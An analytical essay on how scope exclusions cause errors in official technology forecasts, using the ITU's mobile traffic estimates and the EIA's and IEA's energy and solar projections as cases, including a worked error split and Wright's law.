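# Scope exclusions as a source of error in official technology forecasts, and how to audit them in AI assessments

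## What a scope choice is and how it produces error

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published estimates of mobile traffic growth up to 2020 in its *World mobile telecommunication market forecast* (2005). Its *Assessment of the global mobile broadband deployments and forecasts* (2011) found that actual data traffic was more than five times some of those estimates and had already passed some of the figures for 2020. The forecasters had not foreseen smartphones and tablets, or the new habits of the people who bought them.

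Governments and international agencies publish official technology forecasts to help others plan. Electricity companies build plants that run for decades, and regulators write rules whose costs and benefits arrive long afterward. A forecast can be wrong because the forecaster used a bad number for something in the calculation, such as a price or a growth rate, or because the calculation left something out. Better data will improve the bad numbers but won't add what was left out.

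A scope choice is a decision about which technologies, policies, actors, effects or years an assessment covers. Every assessment requires many such choices, and most do no harm. For example, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, projects the country's energy supply and demand but not how many people the energy industries will employ. That omission matters little to someone who wants to know about electricity. A scope exclusion is a harmful omission, in which a scope choice leaves out something that bears on the forecast quantity, whether or not the forecaster says so.

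Whether an omission is a scope exclusion depends on the quantity being forecast. A channel is a route by which people adopt a technology or by which it has its effect. Smartphone data has at least two channels, the cellular network and the owner's Wi-Fi. The ITU review put the share of indoor smartphone traffic that went over Wi-Fi and fixed lines at 80% to 90%. An official deciding how many radio frequencies the cellular networks need is right to leave that traffic out, but for a researcher asking how much people use their phones, leaving it out would be a very large scope exclusion, even if both used the same table.

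### Who makes the forecasts and who relies on them

Much of the evidence comes from the published record of three agencies. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* each year, with figures for global energy supply, demand, investment and emissions. Its main readers are governments. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, ranks the series among the most influential annual accounts of where the energy system is heading.

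The EIA does a similar job for the United States in its *Annual Energy Outlook*, which looks 25 to 30 years ahead. Its users are easier to trace. According to a Congressional Research Service briefing, *The Annual Energy Outlook (AEO)* (2020), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the EIA's figures to project how many facilities an oil and gas rule would affect, and the federal road safety agency used them for vehicle standards. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would make a particular EIA projection the official baseline for later analysis. Companies use the figures to justify investments. Few comparable analyses exist, according to the briefing, because projecting a whole national energy system over several decades takes so much work. A gap in the EIA's scope can therefore pass into many other people's calculations, and those people have little to check it against.

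The ITU forecasts demand for mobile communications. For the 2005 estimates, it sent out a questionnaire, which about thirty national administrations and organisations answered. The results went into a calculation of how much radio spectrum mobile services would need. Governments used that calculation to prepare for the World Radiocommunication Conference of 2007, the treaty meeting where they decide who may use which frequencies.

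### Forecast, projection, scenario, reference case

The energy agencies would object to the word "forecast", with some reason. A forecast is what the forecaster expects to happen. A projection is a calculation of what would happen if stated assumptions held, and a scenario is one set of such assumptions together with its projection. The title of an EIA (2016) article calls the agency's outlook "a projection, not a prediction". The agency does make forecasts in the strict sense, but they run only two years ahead and appear in a separate monthly publication.

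The IEA also stated in *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) that none of its scenarios is a forecast. It divided them into exploratory and normative scenarios. Exploratory scenarios project forward from today's conditions. Among these, the Current Policies Scenario counts laws and measures already adopted, and the Stated Policies Scenario adds plans that governments have developed but not yet put into force. For normative scenarios, analysts set a goal, such as net zero emissions by 2050, and work out what reaching it would take. If a normative scenario doesn't come true, that isn't evidence that the analysts lacked foresight.

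Readers do not keep to these distinctions. They want one number, and they usually take it from the reference case, the scenario that an agency presents first. In the *Annual Energy Outlook 2026*, the EIA renamed its Reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline", explaining that people had often mistaken the old one for the agency's "preferred, safest, or most likely case". It did not change how it builds the case. *The return of realism in global oil forecasts*, by the National Center for Energy Analytics, a critic of the IEA, refers throughout to "IEA forecasts". The center objected to the IEA's scope choice of dropping the Current Policies Scenario with the 2020 edition of its outlook. This left out the path the critics thought the world was on, and they welcomed the scenario's return in 2025.

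For a regulator who has written an EIA projection into a rule, the gap between the reference case and the outcome is an error, whatever the agency called it. Strictly speaking, a projection has not been tested if its assumptions fail. The Congressional Research Service takes roughly this view, saying that one can expect the EIA's figures to come close to events only if the assumptions behind them are accurate. That is fair to the EIA's modellers but not much use to the regulator. The EIA itself regularly publishes a comparison of its old projections with what happened, so it is fair to the agency to measure and explain the gap.

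Agencies also publish side cases, which vary some of the assumptions. The spread between these cases covers uncertainty about things in the model, not the full range of what could happen. In the EIA's 2020 outlook, wind and solar power would supply 30% of US electricity in 2050 in the reference case and between 18% and 43% across the side cases. That range came from varying the assumed costs of wind, solar and their competitors. In the *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), the EIA reported that in some years natural gas production had exceeded even the side case it designed to show abundant supply.

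### Splitting the error in two

Suppose an agency forecasts a country's solar capacity ten years ahead, counting only solar power stations. (All the numbers are invented.) It predicts 100 gigawatts. Ten years later the country has 120 gigawatts in power stations and another 60 on rooftops.

| | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations, inside the scope | 100 | 120 | −20 |
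| Rooftops, outside the scope | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| All solar | 100 | 180 | −80 |

Write F for the forecast, I for the outcome inside the scope and O for the amount that lay outside it. Then

total error = F − (I + O) = (F − I) − O.

The first part, F − I, is the modelled error, which comes from wrong values for what lay inside the scope. In the example it is −20 gigawatts, and the minus sign means the forecast was too low. The second part, −O, is the omission error, which comes from what lay outside the scope, and it is −60 gigawatts. The split shows where more effort would reduce the error. Even if this agency forecast power stations perfectly, its total would still be 60 gigawatts too low.

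The parts of the formula can cancel. Had the agency forecast 180 gigawatts of power stations, its errors of +60 and −60 would have summed to zero, and a check of the total alone would have missed both. O can also be negative, when the thing left out reduces the forecast quantity. The EIA describes errors in both directions from a single scope choice, the assumption that current laws stay unchanged. New laws have generally reduced the energy the US economy uses per unit of output, so the reference case has typically put that figure too high. Congress has also repeatedly extended tax credits for wind and solar projects that the EIA had assumed would expire, so the projections for renewable power came out too low. In this account of its own record, the EIA does not estimate how much of either error the assumption explains.

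The split is exact as bookkeeping but only approximate as an account of causes, because the thing left out may change the things left in. Rooftop panels, for example, compete with power stations. If the country would have built 140 gigawatts of power stations without rooftop panels, instead of 120, then the agency's forecast was 40 too low even for a country without them. The rooftops added only 40 to the national total after displacing 20, and the error of −80 divides into −40 and −40. The effect could also run the other way. If rooftop sales made panels cheaper for everyone, and power stations would otherwise have reached only 90, then the agency's forecast was 10 too high, and the same error divides into +10 from the modelling and −90 from the omission. Choosing between these divisions takes an estimate of what would have happened without rooftop panels, which nobody can observe, whereas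 the bookkeeping version needs only published statistics.

Sometimes a forecast omits something that has no quantity of its own to subtract. In late 2015 the United States repealed its restrictions on exporting crude oil. The EIA's earlier projections had assumed that the restrictions would stay, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the repeal probably explains some of the fall in net oil imports from 2016 to 2017. Because net imports were in scope, the formula would count the whole miss as modelled error, even though part of it probably came from a legal change that the projections left out.

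Shale gas is harder to classify. Cheap gas displaced coal in US power stations in the 2010s, and coal use fell faster than the EIA had projected. The EIA's model included gas drilling, but with much smaller productivity gains than drillers achieved. This could be classed as a wrong value or as a technology missing from the model, so the scope boundary is hard to draw even though I is easy to measure.

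### Four kinds of exclusion

Scope exclusions in official forecasts mostly take one of four forms. The first is holding policy fixed, which means assuming that today's laws will still be in force at the end of the forecast period. This practice is one suspected cause of the IEA's long run of solar projections that proved too low. The second is leaving out a feedback loop, in which the forecast quantity changes one of its own causes. For example, rising sales of a product can make it cheaper, and the lower price raises sales again. The third is not counting a channel, which means forecasting the right technology but missing one of the routes by which people get it, like the rooftops in the example. The fourth is not listing a technology, which means that the forecaster's categories have no proper place for something that later matters. By the ITU's own account, this happened with smartphones.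 People also tend to give too little weight to whatever a list leaves off, a tendency known as pruning bias.

The kinds overlap in practice. A forecaster who ignores a new subsidy for rooftop panels has held policy fixed and may well have missed a channel too.

### Why forecasters leave things out

Most exclusions have a reason, often a good one. Some follow from the forecaster's task. US law requires the EIA to report each year on energy consumption and supply, and the ITU was preparing a conference on radio frequencies, so neither needed to forecast everything.

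The EIA defends its fixed-policy assumption mainly on grounds of neutrality. The agency, whose analyses by law need no other official's approval, says that it neither formulates nor advocates policy, so it will not guess what Congress will pass. The assumption also has a practical purpose, because legislators use the baseline to measure what a bill would do, and a baseline that already assumed the bill would pass would show no effect. But the rule can produce a strange baseline. The EPA set limits on carbon dioxide from power plants in 2024 and later proposed to repeal parts of them. The EIA explains in its *Summary of Legislation and Regulations Included in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) that it kept the limits in because no final decision came before its cut-off date of December 2025. Choices like this can change the results greatly. The EIA projects that electric cars will make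 up about 40% to 46% of the light vehicles on American roads in 2050 with the EPA's 2024 vehicle emission standards in place, and about 18% without them.

Other gaps result from missing data. The IEA left its Announced Pledges Scenario, which assumes every country meets its climate targets in full and on time, out of its 2025 outlook because many governments had not yet updated their targets and the scenario would have given only a "partial picture". The EIA left presidential orders on nuclear power and coal out of its 2026 outlook because they had too little detail to model. Particular exclusions are open to dispute, but critics and defenders alike seem to accept that a made-up number for an unwritten policy is not obviously better than none.

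Agencies also limit scope because of their budgets and the tools they already have. The EIA takes its assumptions about economic growth from a commercial model, which supplies three growth paths that the agency cannot adjust in small steps. The paths range from 1.2% to 2.2% a year up to 2050. The fastest only matches the average US growth rate between 2000 and 2025, and the EIA says it is working on a wider range. Its model handles established nuclear plant designs but is poorly suited to microreactors or fusion. The EIA said in 2016 that it does not try to identify disruptive technologies or predict when they will arrive, which would be hard to do well at any budget. The EIA publishes these limits, so a reader who disagrees with its treatment of a tax credit can look it up and adjust for it, which readers of the ITU's 2005 estimates could not do for smartphones.

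## Energy projections that hold policy fixed

The EIA and the IEA publish their rules for which policies to count, so anyone can look up what the rules leave out. The effect of these rules on a solar projection is less obvious, because modellers must first turn the included laws into prices, targets and limits on construction, and the result also depends on the model's other assumptions, especially about costs.

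### How a rule about laws becomes a solar projection

Suppose a government refunds 30% of the cost of any new solar plant, under a law that lapses in two years. (The numbers here and in the next example are invented.) The modeller lists the laws in force on a cut-off date and converts each one into a model input. The refund lowers the owner's cost from $1,000 to $700 per kilowatt. Companies in the model build whatever is cheapest, which is solar as long as the owner pays less than $800. They therefore build solar for two years, and they hurry to finish before the law lapses.

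After that the owner pays the full price. Suppose a plant still costs $1,000 then, and the modeller expects the cost to fall by 5% a year. The cost stays above $800 for four years, so companies in the model build no solar until the fifth. If the modeller expects a 10% fall, they wait only two years, and if the legislature renews the refund they don't wait at all. In a real model, which has sunny and cloudy regions and local as well as national laws, construction would slump rather than stop, but the harm from the expiry would still depend on the cost assumption. A modeller who expects costs to fall too slowly will also overestimate how much solar needs the subsidy, so when the projection turns out too low, it is hard to tell whether the cost assumption or the assumed expiry caused the error.

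When projections hold policy fixed, capacity targets tend to produce flat annual additions. Suppose a country has 50 gigawatts (GW) of solar power in 2025 and a law requiring 100 GW by 2030. The modeller spreads the missing 50 GW evenly, at 10 GW a year. Companies build 15 GW a year instead, so by 2027 the country has 80 GW, and the government raises the target to 155 GW by 2032. The next edition of the projection shows 15 GW a year, flat again. The modeller has correctly held policy fixed both times, but the projections will keep coming out too low for as long as the government keeps raising its targets.

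"Flat" here describes annual additions, the capacity that companies install in a year. When additions are flat, total capacity still grows by the same amount each year.

### Which policies the IEA counts

The IEA's scenarios have differed in which policies they count. In 2010 the agency renamed its Reference Scenario the Current Policies Scenario. It also added a New Policies Scenario, which counted governments' plans as well as their laws, and made this the central one. The agency renamed the New Policies Scenario the Stated Policies Scenario in 2019, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Profound shifts’ underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook* (2019).

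The IEA dropped its Current Policies Scenario in 2020, saying that it was "difficult to imagine" such a path prevailing in the circumstances of the time. A year later, according to its *Key themes of WEO 2021* (2021), it added the Announced Pledges Scenario and the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario. The goal of the Net Zero scenario is to limit global warming to 1.5°C. In an older normative scenario, the world had until 2070 to reach net zero.

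| Scenario | What the IEA counts | Editions of the *World Energy Outlook* |
|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | Laws and measures already adopted | 2010 to 2019, 2025, 2026 |
| New Policies, later Stated Policies | Those, plus developed plans not yet in force | Every year since 2010, under the later name since 2019 |
| Announced Pledges | Climate pledges, met in full and on time | 2021 to 2024 |
| Net Zero Emissions by 2050 | Whatever the goal requires | Every year since 2021, after a first sketch in 2020 |

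The Stated Policies scenario involves more judgement than the table suggests. Critics in the United States have presented it as a scenario in which every government gets what it wants. The IEA replies that it does not assume governments will meet their targets. Its analysts consider each country's markets, infrastructure and finance, and leave out aspirational goals such as those in the Paris Agreement.

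Neither the Current Policies scenario nor the Stated Policies scenario includes measures that no government has yet proposed. This omission hardly matters over two or three years, but it matters a good deal over 25 because governments will adopt many of the relevant laws after the analysts have finished. Counting today's plans extends the scope by only a few years.

### The record, edition by edition

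Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, has drawn and updated a chart that made the IEA's record on solar forecasts famous. It compares the solar capacity the world added each year with the additions projected in each edition of the IEA's outlook. Actual additions climb steeply, while each projection stays nearly flat from its starting point. According to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*, Hoekstra's comparison found that the IEA's projections had been too low every year since 2002.

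*A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, a post on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's blog, reports that annual installations of solar photovoltaic (PV) panels stay at about their current level in the New Policies Scenario. Each edition starts from a higher level because the IEA has updated its data, but after the first year the trend hardly differs from the previous edition's. The invented country with its rising targets would produce the same pattern, but so would a model that underestimates how much growth in sales makes panels cheaper, which is Koomey's main complaint.

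When a market is growing quickly, a projection that holds annual additions flat soon falls far short. By the IEA's own figures, annual additions rose tenfold between 2015 and 2024, to about 540 GW, which puts the 2015 figure at about 54 GW. A projection that kept additions at the 2015 level would have predicted about 490 GW of new capacity over the following nine years. Steady growth to the 2024 level, at nearly 30% a year, would have brought about 2,150 GW, more than four times as much. This calculation is an illustration, and the IEA did not publish exactly this projection.

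The IEA's projections in the chart were all too low, which counts against bad luck as an explanation, because bad luck would have made some of them too high. The New Policies Scenario already included governments' plans, so widening the scope from laws to plans did not fix the problem. Either the plans were much too modest, which is possible, or something else in the modelling was also wrong.

The largest check of the outlooks so far is a 2025 study from LUT University in Finland, *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, by Gabriel Lopez, Yousef Pourjamal and Christian Breyer. It compares the projections in every *World Energy Outlook* published from 1993 to 2022 with what happened, and separates outlook scenarios, which follow from current policy, from normative ones. In a column for the trade publication pv magazine, Lopez, Breyer and Dominik Keiner reported that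 the projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate, but those of renewable power had mostly been too low, above all for solar.

Lopez, Pourjamal and Breyer also released their data, which Roger Pielke Jr. of the American Enterprise Institute used for a more detailed comparison in *Hits and Misses* (Pielke, 2025). They may not share his interpretation. The outlook scenarios tracked total demand well for almost three decades, except during the financial crisis and the pandemic. The normative scenarios projected that demand would level off from about 2020, but it kept rising. Projections for coal power varied widely even in the outlook scenarios. The 2006 to 2008 editions projected a massive increase, which the IEA had cut substantially by 2010. It cut its coal projections dramatically again from 2020 to 2022.

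So the agency got the total about right but some of the parts badly wrong. Population and income probably drive most of the total, and they change slowly regardless of energy policy. Which fuels people use depends much more on policy and on the relative cost of new technologies. The outlook has been a decent guide for a finance ministry that wants to know how much energy the world will use, but an electricity company choosing between a coal plant and a solar farm in 2007 would have been better off without it.

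The normative results are harder to blame on fixed policy, because analysts can assume any law that a normative scenario's goal requires. Yet in the IEA's 2022 Net Zero scenario, annual solar additions did not peak until 2040, at 657 GW. Lopez and colleagues compare that peak with 593 GW for 2024. Their column labels this figure "total installed capacity", but it must be the capacity added that year, because they compare it with an annual rate. The IEA's own figure for 2024 additions is about 540 GW. By either figure, the world added more than four-fifths of the scenario's peak in 2024, 16 years before the peak year.

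A reader could defend the IEA here, since a path to net zero can use less solar if it uses more of something else. The IEA's normative scenarios did use more nuclear power, which they had growing rapidly, but actual nuclear output has trailed all of them since 2010. The IEA was therefore too low on solar and too high on nuclear, in scenarios where policy was not a constraint. Pielke asks whether policy, technology, economics or flawed scenarios explain the two gaps, and leaves the question open. I would add—

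tentatively, that the analysts may have trusted large, familiar kinds of power plant more than small, new ones.

Lopez and colleagues blame the way the IEA models the rest of the energy system, which they say includes too little storage and too few uses for cheap solar power, such as making hydrogen-based fuels for ships, aircraft and chemical plants. They have an interest in this conclusion, because earlier work from their university put solar capacity at 63.4 terawatts (TW, thousands of gigawatts) in 2050, about four times the 15.5 TW in the IEA's Net Zero scenario. Their finding that past projections were too low doesn't depend on that number, though. In *IEA World Energy Outlook*, a review of the outlooks from 2000 to 2020, Sven Teske of the University of Technology Sydney also found that the IEA had underestimated renewables, and that it had overestimated fossil fuels, nuclear power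 and carbon capture.

### The EIA's defence of current law

The EIA's rule is simpler than the IEA's. It assumes current law, so a law with an end date expires on that date in the model. Critics said this rule had led the agency to persistently underestimate wind and solar power, and the EIA (2016) published a reply.

Its main example is wind power. The reference case that the EIA published in December 2008 projected that US wind capacity would reach 44 GW by 2014. The actual figure was 66 GW. Two months later, the president signed a stimulus law that extended the tax credits for wind by four years. In April 2009 the EIA published an updated projection that took the new law into account and had wind reaching 66 GW by 2014.

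This is unusually strong evidence because the same agency projected the same quantity twice within a few months, before and after a large change in the law. Usually nobody knows what a projection would have been under the policies that came later. On these figures, the omitted law accounts for essentially all of the 22 GW shortfall, leaving little modelling error.

This is still a single case, and the choice of year may make the projection look more accurate. After the stimulus law, Congress let the wind credit expire and then revived it three times. The EIA attributes extra growth in 2015 to the first two revivals, but its comparison ends in 2014. The April 2009 projection could not have included those revivals, so it would probably have looked somewhat less accurate in a comparison for 2015.

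For solar power the reply is much weaker. A chart in the review shows that the EIA's solar capacity figures closely match the solar industry's, but these are estimates of capacity that already existed, so they don't show how well the agency projected future capacity. The EIA conceded that, like many other observers, it had not anticipated the sharp fall in solar costs, an error that accounting for changes in American law would not have corrected.

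The agency added that policy remained a dominant driver of wind and solar growth over the next decade in its projections, even when it assumed lower costs. That may well be true, but the result comes from the model whose treatment of costs the critics were questioning.

As the first example showed, the two errors also amplify each other. Until December 2015, the law set the 30% solar credit to expire at the end of 2016. A model with that expiry and overly high panel costs would show a deep slump in 2017, and no one could tell from the chart how much of it came from each. The EIA could separate them by rerunning an old edition with the later law and the old costs, and then with the old law and the later costs. The 2009 update was in effect the first of these runs, for wind.

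The EIA also defends the rule as neutral. It is neutral between political parties, but it affects technologies unequally. Support for wind and solar came as credits that Congress had to keep renewing, so the rule removed that support from the projections every few years. A technology with a permanent tax break would have kept its advantage. By 2016 Congress had renewed the wind credit so often that expiry was less likely than renewal, but the EIA still had to assume expiry. The agency could hardly have done otherwise in a baseline that legislators use to measure the effect of a renewal, but it can show renewal in a side case.

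### Whether "not a forecast" is an answer

The IEA's shorter reply to Hoekstra's chart is that none of its scenarios is a forecast. This is logically sound, since governments did more than the scenarios assumed.

But a conditional projection can still be wrong, and supplying the condition is a way to test it. The EIA did that by accident with wind in 2009, and its model passed. A similar test of the IEA would put the policies that governments actually adopted after 2010 into the 2010 model and see whether the solar boom appeared. Without such a test, calling a projection "not a forecast" lets its defenders dismiss contrary evidence but gives no reason to believe it. The analysts de Vos and de Jager (2014) compared old outlooks with events in *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables*, written for the energy site Energy Post. They accepted that the scenarios were sketches of possible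 paths, but added that the yearly editions make a check easy and that scenario builders do not much like looking back.

The way people use the outlook also weakens the reply. *Flawed forecasts*, a sharply critical article about the IEA in the Canadian business magazine Corporate Knights, reports that investors and government ministers use the scenarios to decide where to invest and what policies to adopt. The National Center for Energy Analytics, which criticises the IEA from the opposite side, names much the same readers. The IEA has encouraged this use by describing its outlook as the world's "most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections", as quoted in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020). It can expect people to plan around projections it describes this way.

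Some readers do keep the scenarios apart. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility, which campaigns among shareholders, sent investors a bulletin, *IEA 2025 World Energy Outlook* (2025), that described a high-risk future as increasingly "a matter of choice", which is how the IEA wants people to read a set of scenarios. But Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist who writes the newsletter Sustainability by Numbers, collected headlines from the *Financial Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and others that mistook one scenario, Current Policies, for the IEA's prediction and announced that oil and gas use would rise until 2050.

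### The return of Current Policies

The IEA brought that scenario back in its November 2025 outlook, after months of public criticism from the Trump administration. The United States pays about 14% of the agency's budget. Evans cites a July 2025 Politico report of a "ratcheted-up US pressure campaign". Some Republicans complained that the IEA's projections of an early peak in oil demand had discouraged investment in fossil fuels. The IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, gave another reason. New Energy World quotes him as saying that governments' policies had come to diverge substantially and that policymakers needed a framework that covered the differences.

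Both accounts may be true. The pressure is well documented and the timing fits, but the scenario also has a legitimate use, because the US government was abandoning plans that the Stated Policies Scenario would otherwise have counted. The scenario's placement is more revealing, since Current Policies came first in both the 2025 report and its data tables, and readers tend to take the first scenario as the forecast. The complaint about investment also weakens the claim that these scenarios are only "what if" exercises, because people have little reason to lobby over a calculation that no one acts on.

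The answer to the critics' main question depends on the scenario. Under Stated Policies, oil demand peaks at 102 million barrels a day around 2030. Under Current Policies, it keeps growing and is 11% above today's level in 2050, while gas demand grows by 31%. Global warming reaches 2.5°C by 2100 under Stated Policies and 2.9°C under Current Policies.

Holding policy fixed in the Current Policies Scenario means assuming that many governments drop plans or targets. Japan and South Korea do not carry out their latest electricity plans, European countries miss their dates for closing coal plants, and California does not extend its clean energy targets. Brazil, Turkey and India do not start their planned carbon markets. The IEA warned against calling the scenario "business as usual", because in markets where new technologies are already spreading fast, business as usual would mean that they keep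 spreading.

Ritchie's article *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* shows how holding policy fixed affects projections for electric cars. In the scenario, their share of sales rises to nearly 100% in China and the European Union by 2035, because laws there require or strongly favour them. Elsewhere the share stays roughly flat, since most other countries have no law that would raise it and the IEA assumes no new policy on charging points. The global share rises from 25% to 40% by 2035, then falls slightly because a growing proportion of the world's cars are sold in countries where the share is roughly flat.

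Ritchie finds it implausible that sales in all those countries would level off at the same time and permanently while electric cars keep getting cheaper. Later evidence supports this view. The IEA's *Close to 30% of cars sold this year*, from 2026, reported that electric car sales in Southeast Asia more than doubled in 2025 and reached almost 20% of the market there. The global share it gives for 2026 already covers about a third of the rise that Current Policies projects by 2035. Part of this growth is a response to an energy crisis that the 2025 outlook could not have included, but the 2025 sales in Southeast Asia came before the crisis. The IEA's *Stepping up the pace of change?* puts the global share above 50% by 2035 under Stated Policies.

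For solar, the Current Policies Scenario has additions averaging 540 GW a year to 2035, about the level of 2024. The IEA explains that grids will find it increasingly hard to absorb solar and wind power if governments do nothing more to help. Costs still fall in the scenario, but as Ritchie explains, falling costs change the energy system only as far as today's policies allow. Under Stated Policies the average is 650 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Counting governments' plans therefore adds 110 GW a year, or about 20%. That is small compared with the tenfold growth of the previous nine years, which suggests that a projection can stay flat even when its rule for counting policies is fairly generous.

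Ritchie calls the 540 GW figure overly pessimistic and notes that it repeats the pattern in Hoekstra's chart, but objects to it less than to the assumption about cars. Solar has already doubled many times and can't do so indefinitely, and when China slows down, other countries may be too small to make up the difference. In 2025, pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* reported that additions were approaching 600 GW that year, above the scenario's average. There is some sign of a slowdown, though. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* reported that additions of renewable power as a whole fell in 2026.

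The IEA kept Current Policies alongside Stated Policies and Net Zero in its outlook of 19 November 2026, and gave it its own chapter. By then the Hormuz crisis had caused what the agency called the largest energy shock in history, and many governments were turning to electrification to protect themselves from another. Even so, Evans reports, the main scenarios changed little from the year before. The IEA dealt with the crisis partly through a separate new "case", in which governments respond further and demand for oil and gas falls more steeply. That is a reasonable way to handle policies that do not exist yet, and it shows readers what the main scenarios omit, though they may not read past the first chapter to find it.

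The IEA also publishes forecasts of solar power in a separate annual report on renewables, and it cannot defend these as only scenarios. In November 2026 it forecast 3.6 TW of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That is 600 GW a year over six years, close to what the IEA had expected for 2025. The previous year's forecast, for 2025 to 2030, was also about 3.6 TW. So even the IEA's forecasts show nearly flat annual additions. They may be right this time if the market is maturing. If additions start climbing again, the error will have to lie partly in how the agency's analysts think about cost and growth.

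## Energy models that cut the link between growth and cost

Manufacturers get better at making solar panels as they make more of them. Each panel then costs less, so more people buy them and production grows again. A forecast that leaves out either the effect of sales on cost or the effect of cost on sales will tend to project too little solar power, even if it accounts for every future law.

Engineers describe the first half with Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published in 1936:

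cost = c0 × (x / x0)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, the total ever made, while x0 and c0 are the cumulative production and unit cost at the starting date. The exponent b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each time x doubles, the unit cost is multiplied by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall in unit cost per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). A b of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%, and a b of 0.415 gives 25%. Koomey puts the historical rate for solar panels between those two figures.

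Going from 1 GW to 2 GW cuts the cost by the same percentage as going from 500 GW to 1,000 GW. A young technology can therefore get much cheaper through fairly small sales, while an old one needs far larger sales for the same percentage cut.

### Twenty years of flat additions

Koomey asked how annual solar installations could stay near 100 GW for two decades, as in the IEA's projections, while panels kept getting cheaper. The world had about 500 GW of solar capacity at that point. Installed capacity is a reasonable stand-in for cumulative production, because few panels have worn out yet. Twenty years at 100 GW a year would bring the total to 2,500 GW, five times the starting figure, or 2.3 doublings. That would cut the cost by about 40% at a learning rate of 20%, and by 49% at a rate of 25%, yet the projections show no increase in annual installations.

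Wright's law describes only how sales affect cost, so estimating how many more panels people would buy at a lower cost requires a second assumption. The table uses a 20% learning rate and three invented responses to a lower cost, with sales adjusting continuously.

| If the cost halves, annual sales | Additions after 20 years (GW a year) | Total capacity (GW) | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay the same | 100 | 2,500 | 40% |
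| double | about 190 | about 3,500 | 46% |
| quadruple | about 500 | about 6,000 | 55% |

The flat projection belongs in the first row, which is the least plausible of the three. But even the bottom row gives annual additions of only about 190 GW in 2024, roughly six years after the starting point, while actual additions reached about 540 GW. Either buyers responded to cost much more strongly than that row assumes, or new policies caused much of the growth, and probably both are true.

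Holding annual additions flat also slows the projected fall in cost. At 100 GW a year, the first doubling of cumulative capacity takes five years, the second ten and the third twenty, so the annual fall in cost shrinks from more than 4% at the start to little more than 1% at the end. A modeller who caps additions will then see the cost curve flatten, which may look like a good reason for the cap.

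Koomey also objects to the differences between the scenarios. In the 2017 outlook, annual installations in 2040 were almost twice as high under New Policies as under Current Policies, and about twice as high again in a more ambitious climate scenario. Koomey concludes that the IEA treated policy as the main driver of solar growth, perhaps the only one, and asks why, if policy drove the previous decade's growth, the same policies would now produce none. This argument is weaker than the one about cost, because the answer depends on the kind of policy. A fixed capacity target does give flat additions, as in the invented country with its 100 GW law, but a fixed subsidy per panel would let sales rise as panels got cheaper.

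The bookkeeping formula would count the whole shortfall as modelled error, as with US oil imports. An agency that relied on it would therefore look for better cost data even though it needed a different model.

Koomey suspects that the IEA's model has built-in limits on the share of wind and solar power, but this is an inference from the model's results. The evidence on costs is better. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected the solar cost projections in the IEA's outlooks from 2001 onward. The IEA did expect costs to fall, so it had not cut the link between growth and cost altogether, but even its most optimistic projections were well above the actual costs that followed.

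### Limits on growth in the EIA's model

The EIA's model is easier to inspect because the agency publishes its assumptions. *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 1999* (1998) shows that the model included some learning, but not much. The capital cost of a new technology usually fell by 10% per doubling up to the fifth plant, 5% per doubling up to the fortieth, and 2.5% per doubling after that. A solar plant in the model had a capacity of 5 megawatts, so the lowest rate applied after only 200 megawatts. At that rate, the 2.3 doublings in Koomey's example would cut the cost by 6%.

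The EIA also added a surcharge for rapid growth, to represent factories and installers struggling to keep up. If a renewable technology's US capacity grew by more than 25% in a year, each further percentage point raised its capital cost by 0.5%. Way and colleagues report that world solar output grew by an average of 44% a year for 30 years. In the EIA's model, growth at that pace would have added 9.5% to the cost, while learning reduced it by about 1.3% a year, so learning would have needed about seven years to offset the surcharge. This comparison only shows relative size, because the surcharge applied to US growth and the 44% is a world figure. Still, the model raised costs when growth was fast, whereas in the real market fast growth went together with falling costs.

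Wind had another surcharge, which raised its capital cost in steps of 20%, 50%, 100% and finally 200% as developers used up a region's best sites. The EIA attributed the increases to poorer land, the cost of upgrading power lines, and competition from other uses of the land.

Osborn, Wood and colleagues, including Koomey, tested these limits at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in *A sensitivity analysis of the treatment of wind energy* (2001). The limits represented the depletion of good sites, the cost of expanding manufacturing quickly, and the difficulty of keeping a grid stable with a lot of weather-dependent power. The team relaxed the limits but kept the basic capital cost of a turbine the same. In the reference case this made very little difference, because wind was too expensive for companies to build much of it anyway.

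The team then added a carbon permit system with a price of $100 a ton, which makes coal and gas power more expensive. The unaltered model projected 15 GW of wind in 2020. With all the limits removed, it projected 168 GW, or 214 GW if regions could also send each other electricity. Osborn and colleagues did not regard the high figures as reasonable projections, since good sites run out. The Department of Energy's renewable energy office paid for the work. The team mainly tested looser limits, for the sound reason that a few early runs with tighter limits had hardly differed from the reference case.

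The finding matters most to someone using the model to judge a climate law. A legislator looking only at the reference case would have had no reason to worry about the limits. But the model's estimate of what a carbon price would do for wind could have differed elevenfold depending on assumptions in the technical documentation. The United States had 66 GW of wind by 2014 without a national carbon price, more than four times what the unaltered model projected for 2020 with one. Tax credits and state laws that the 1999 model did not include explain part of that gap.

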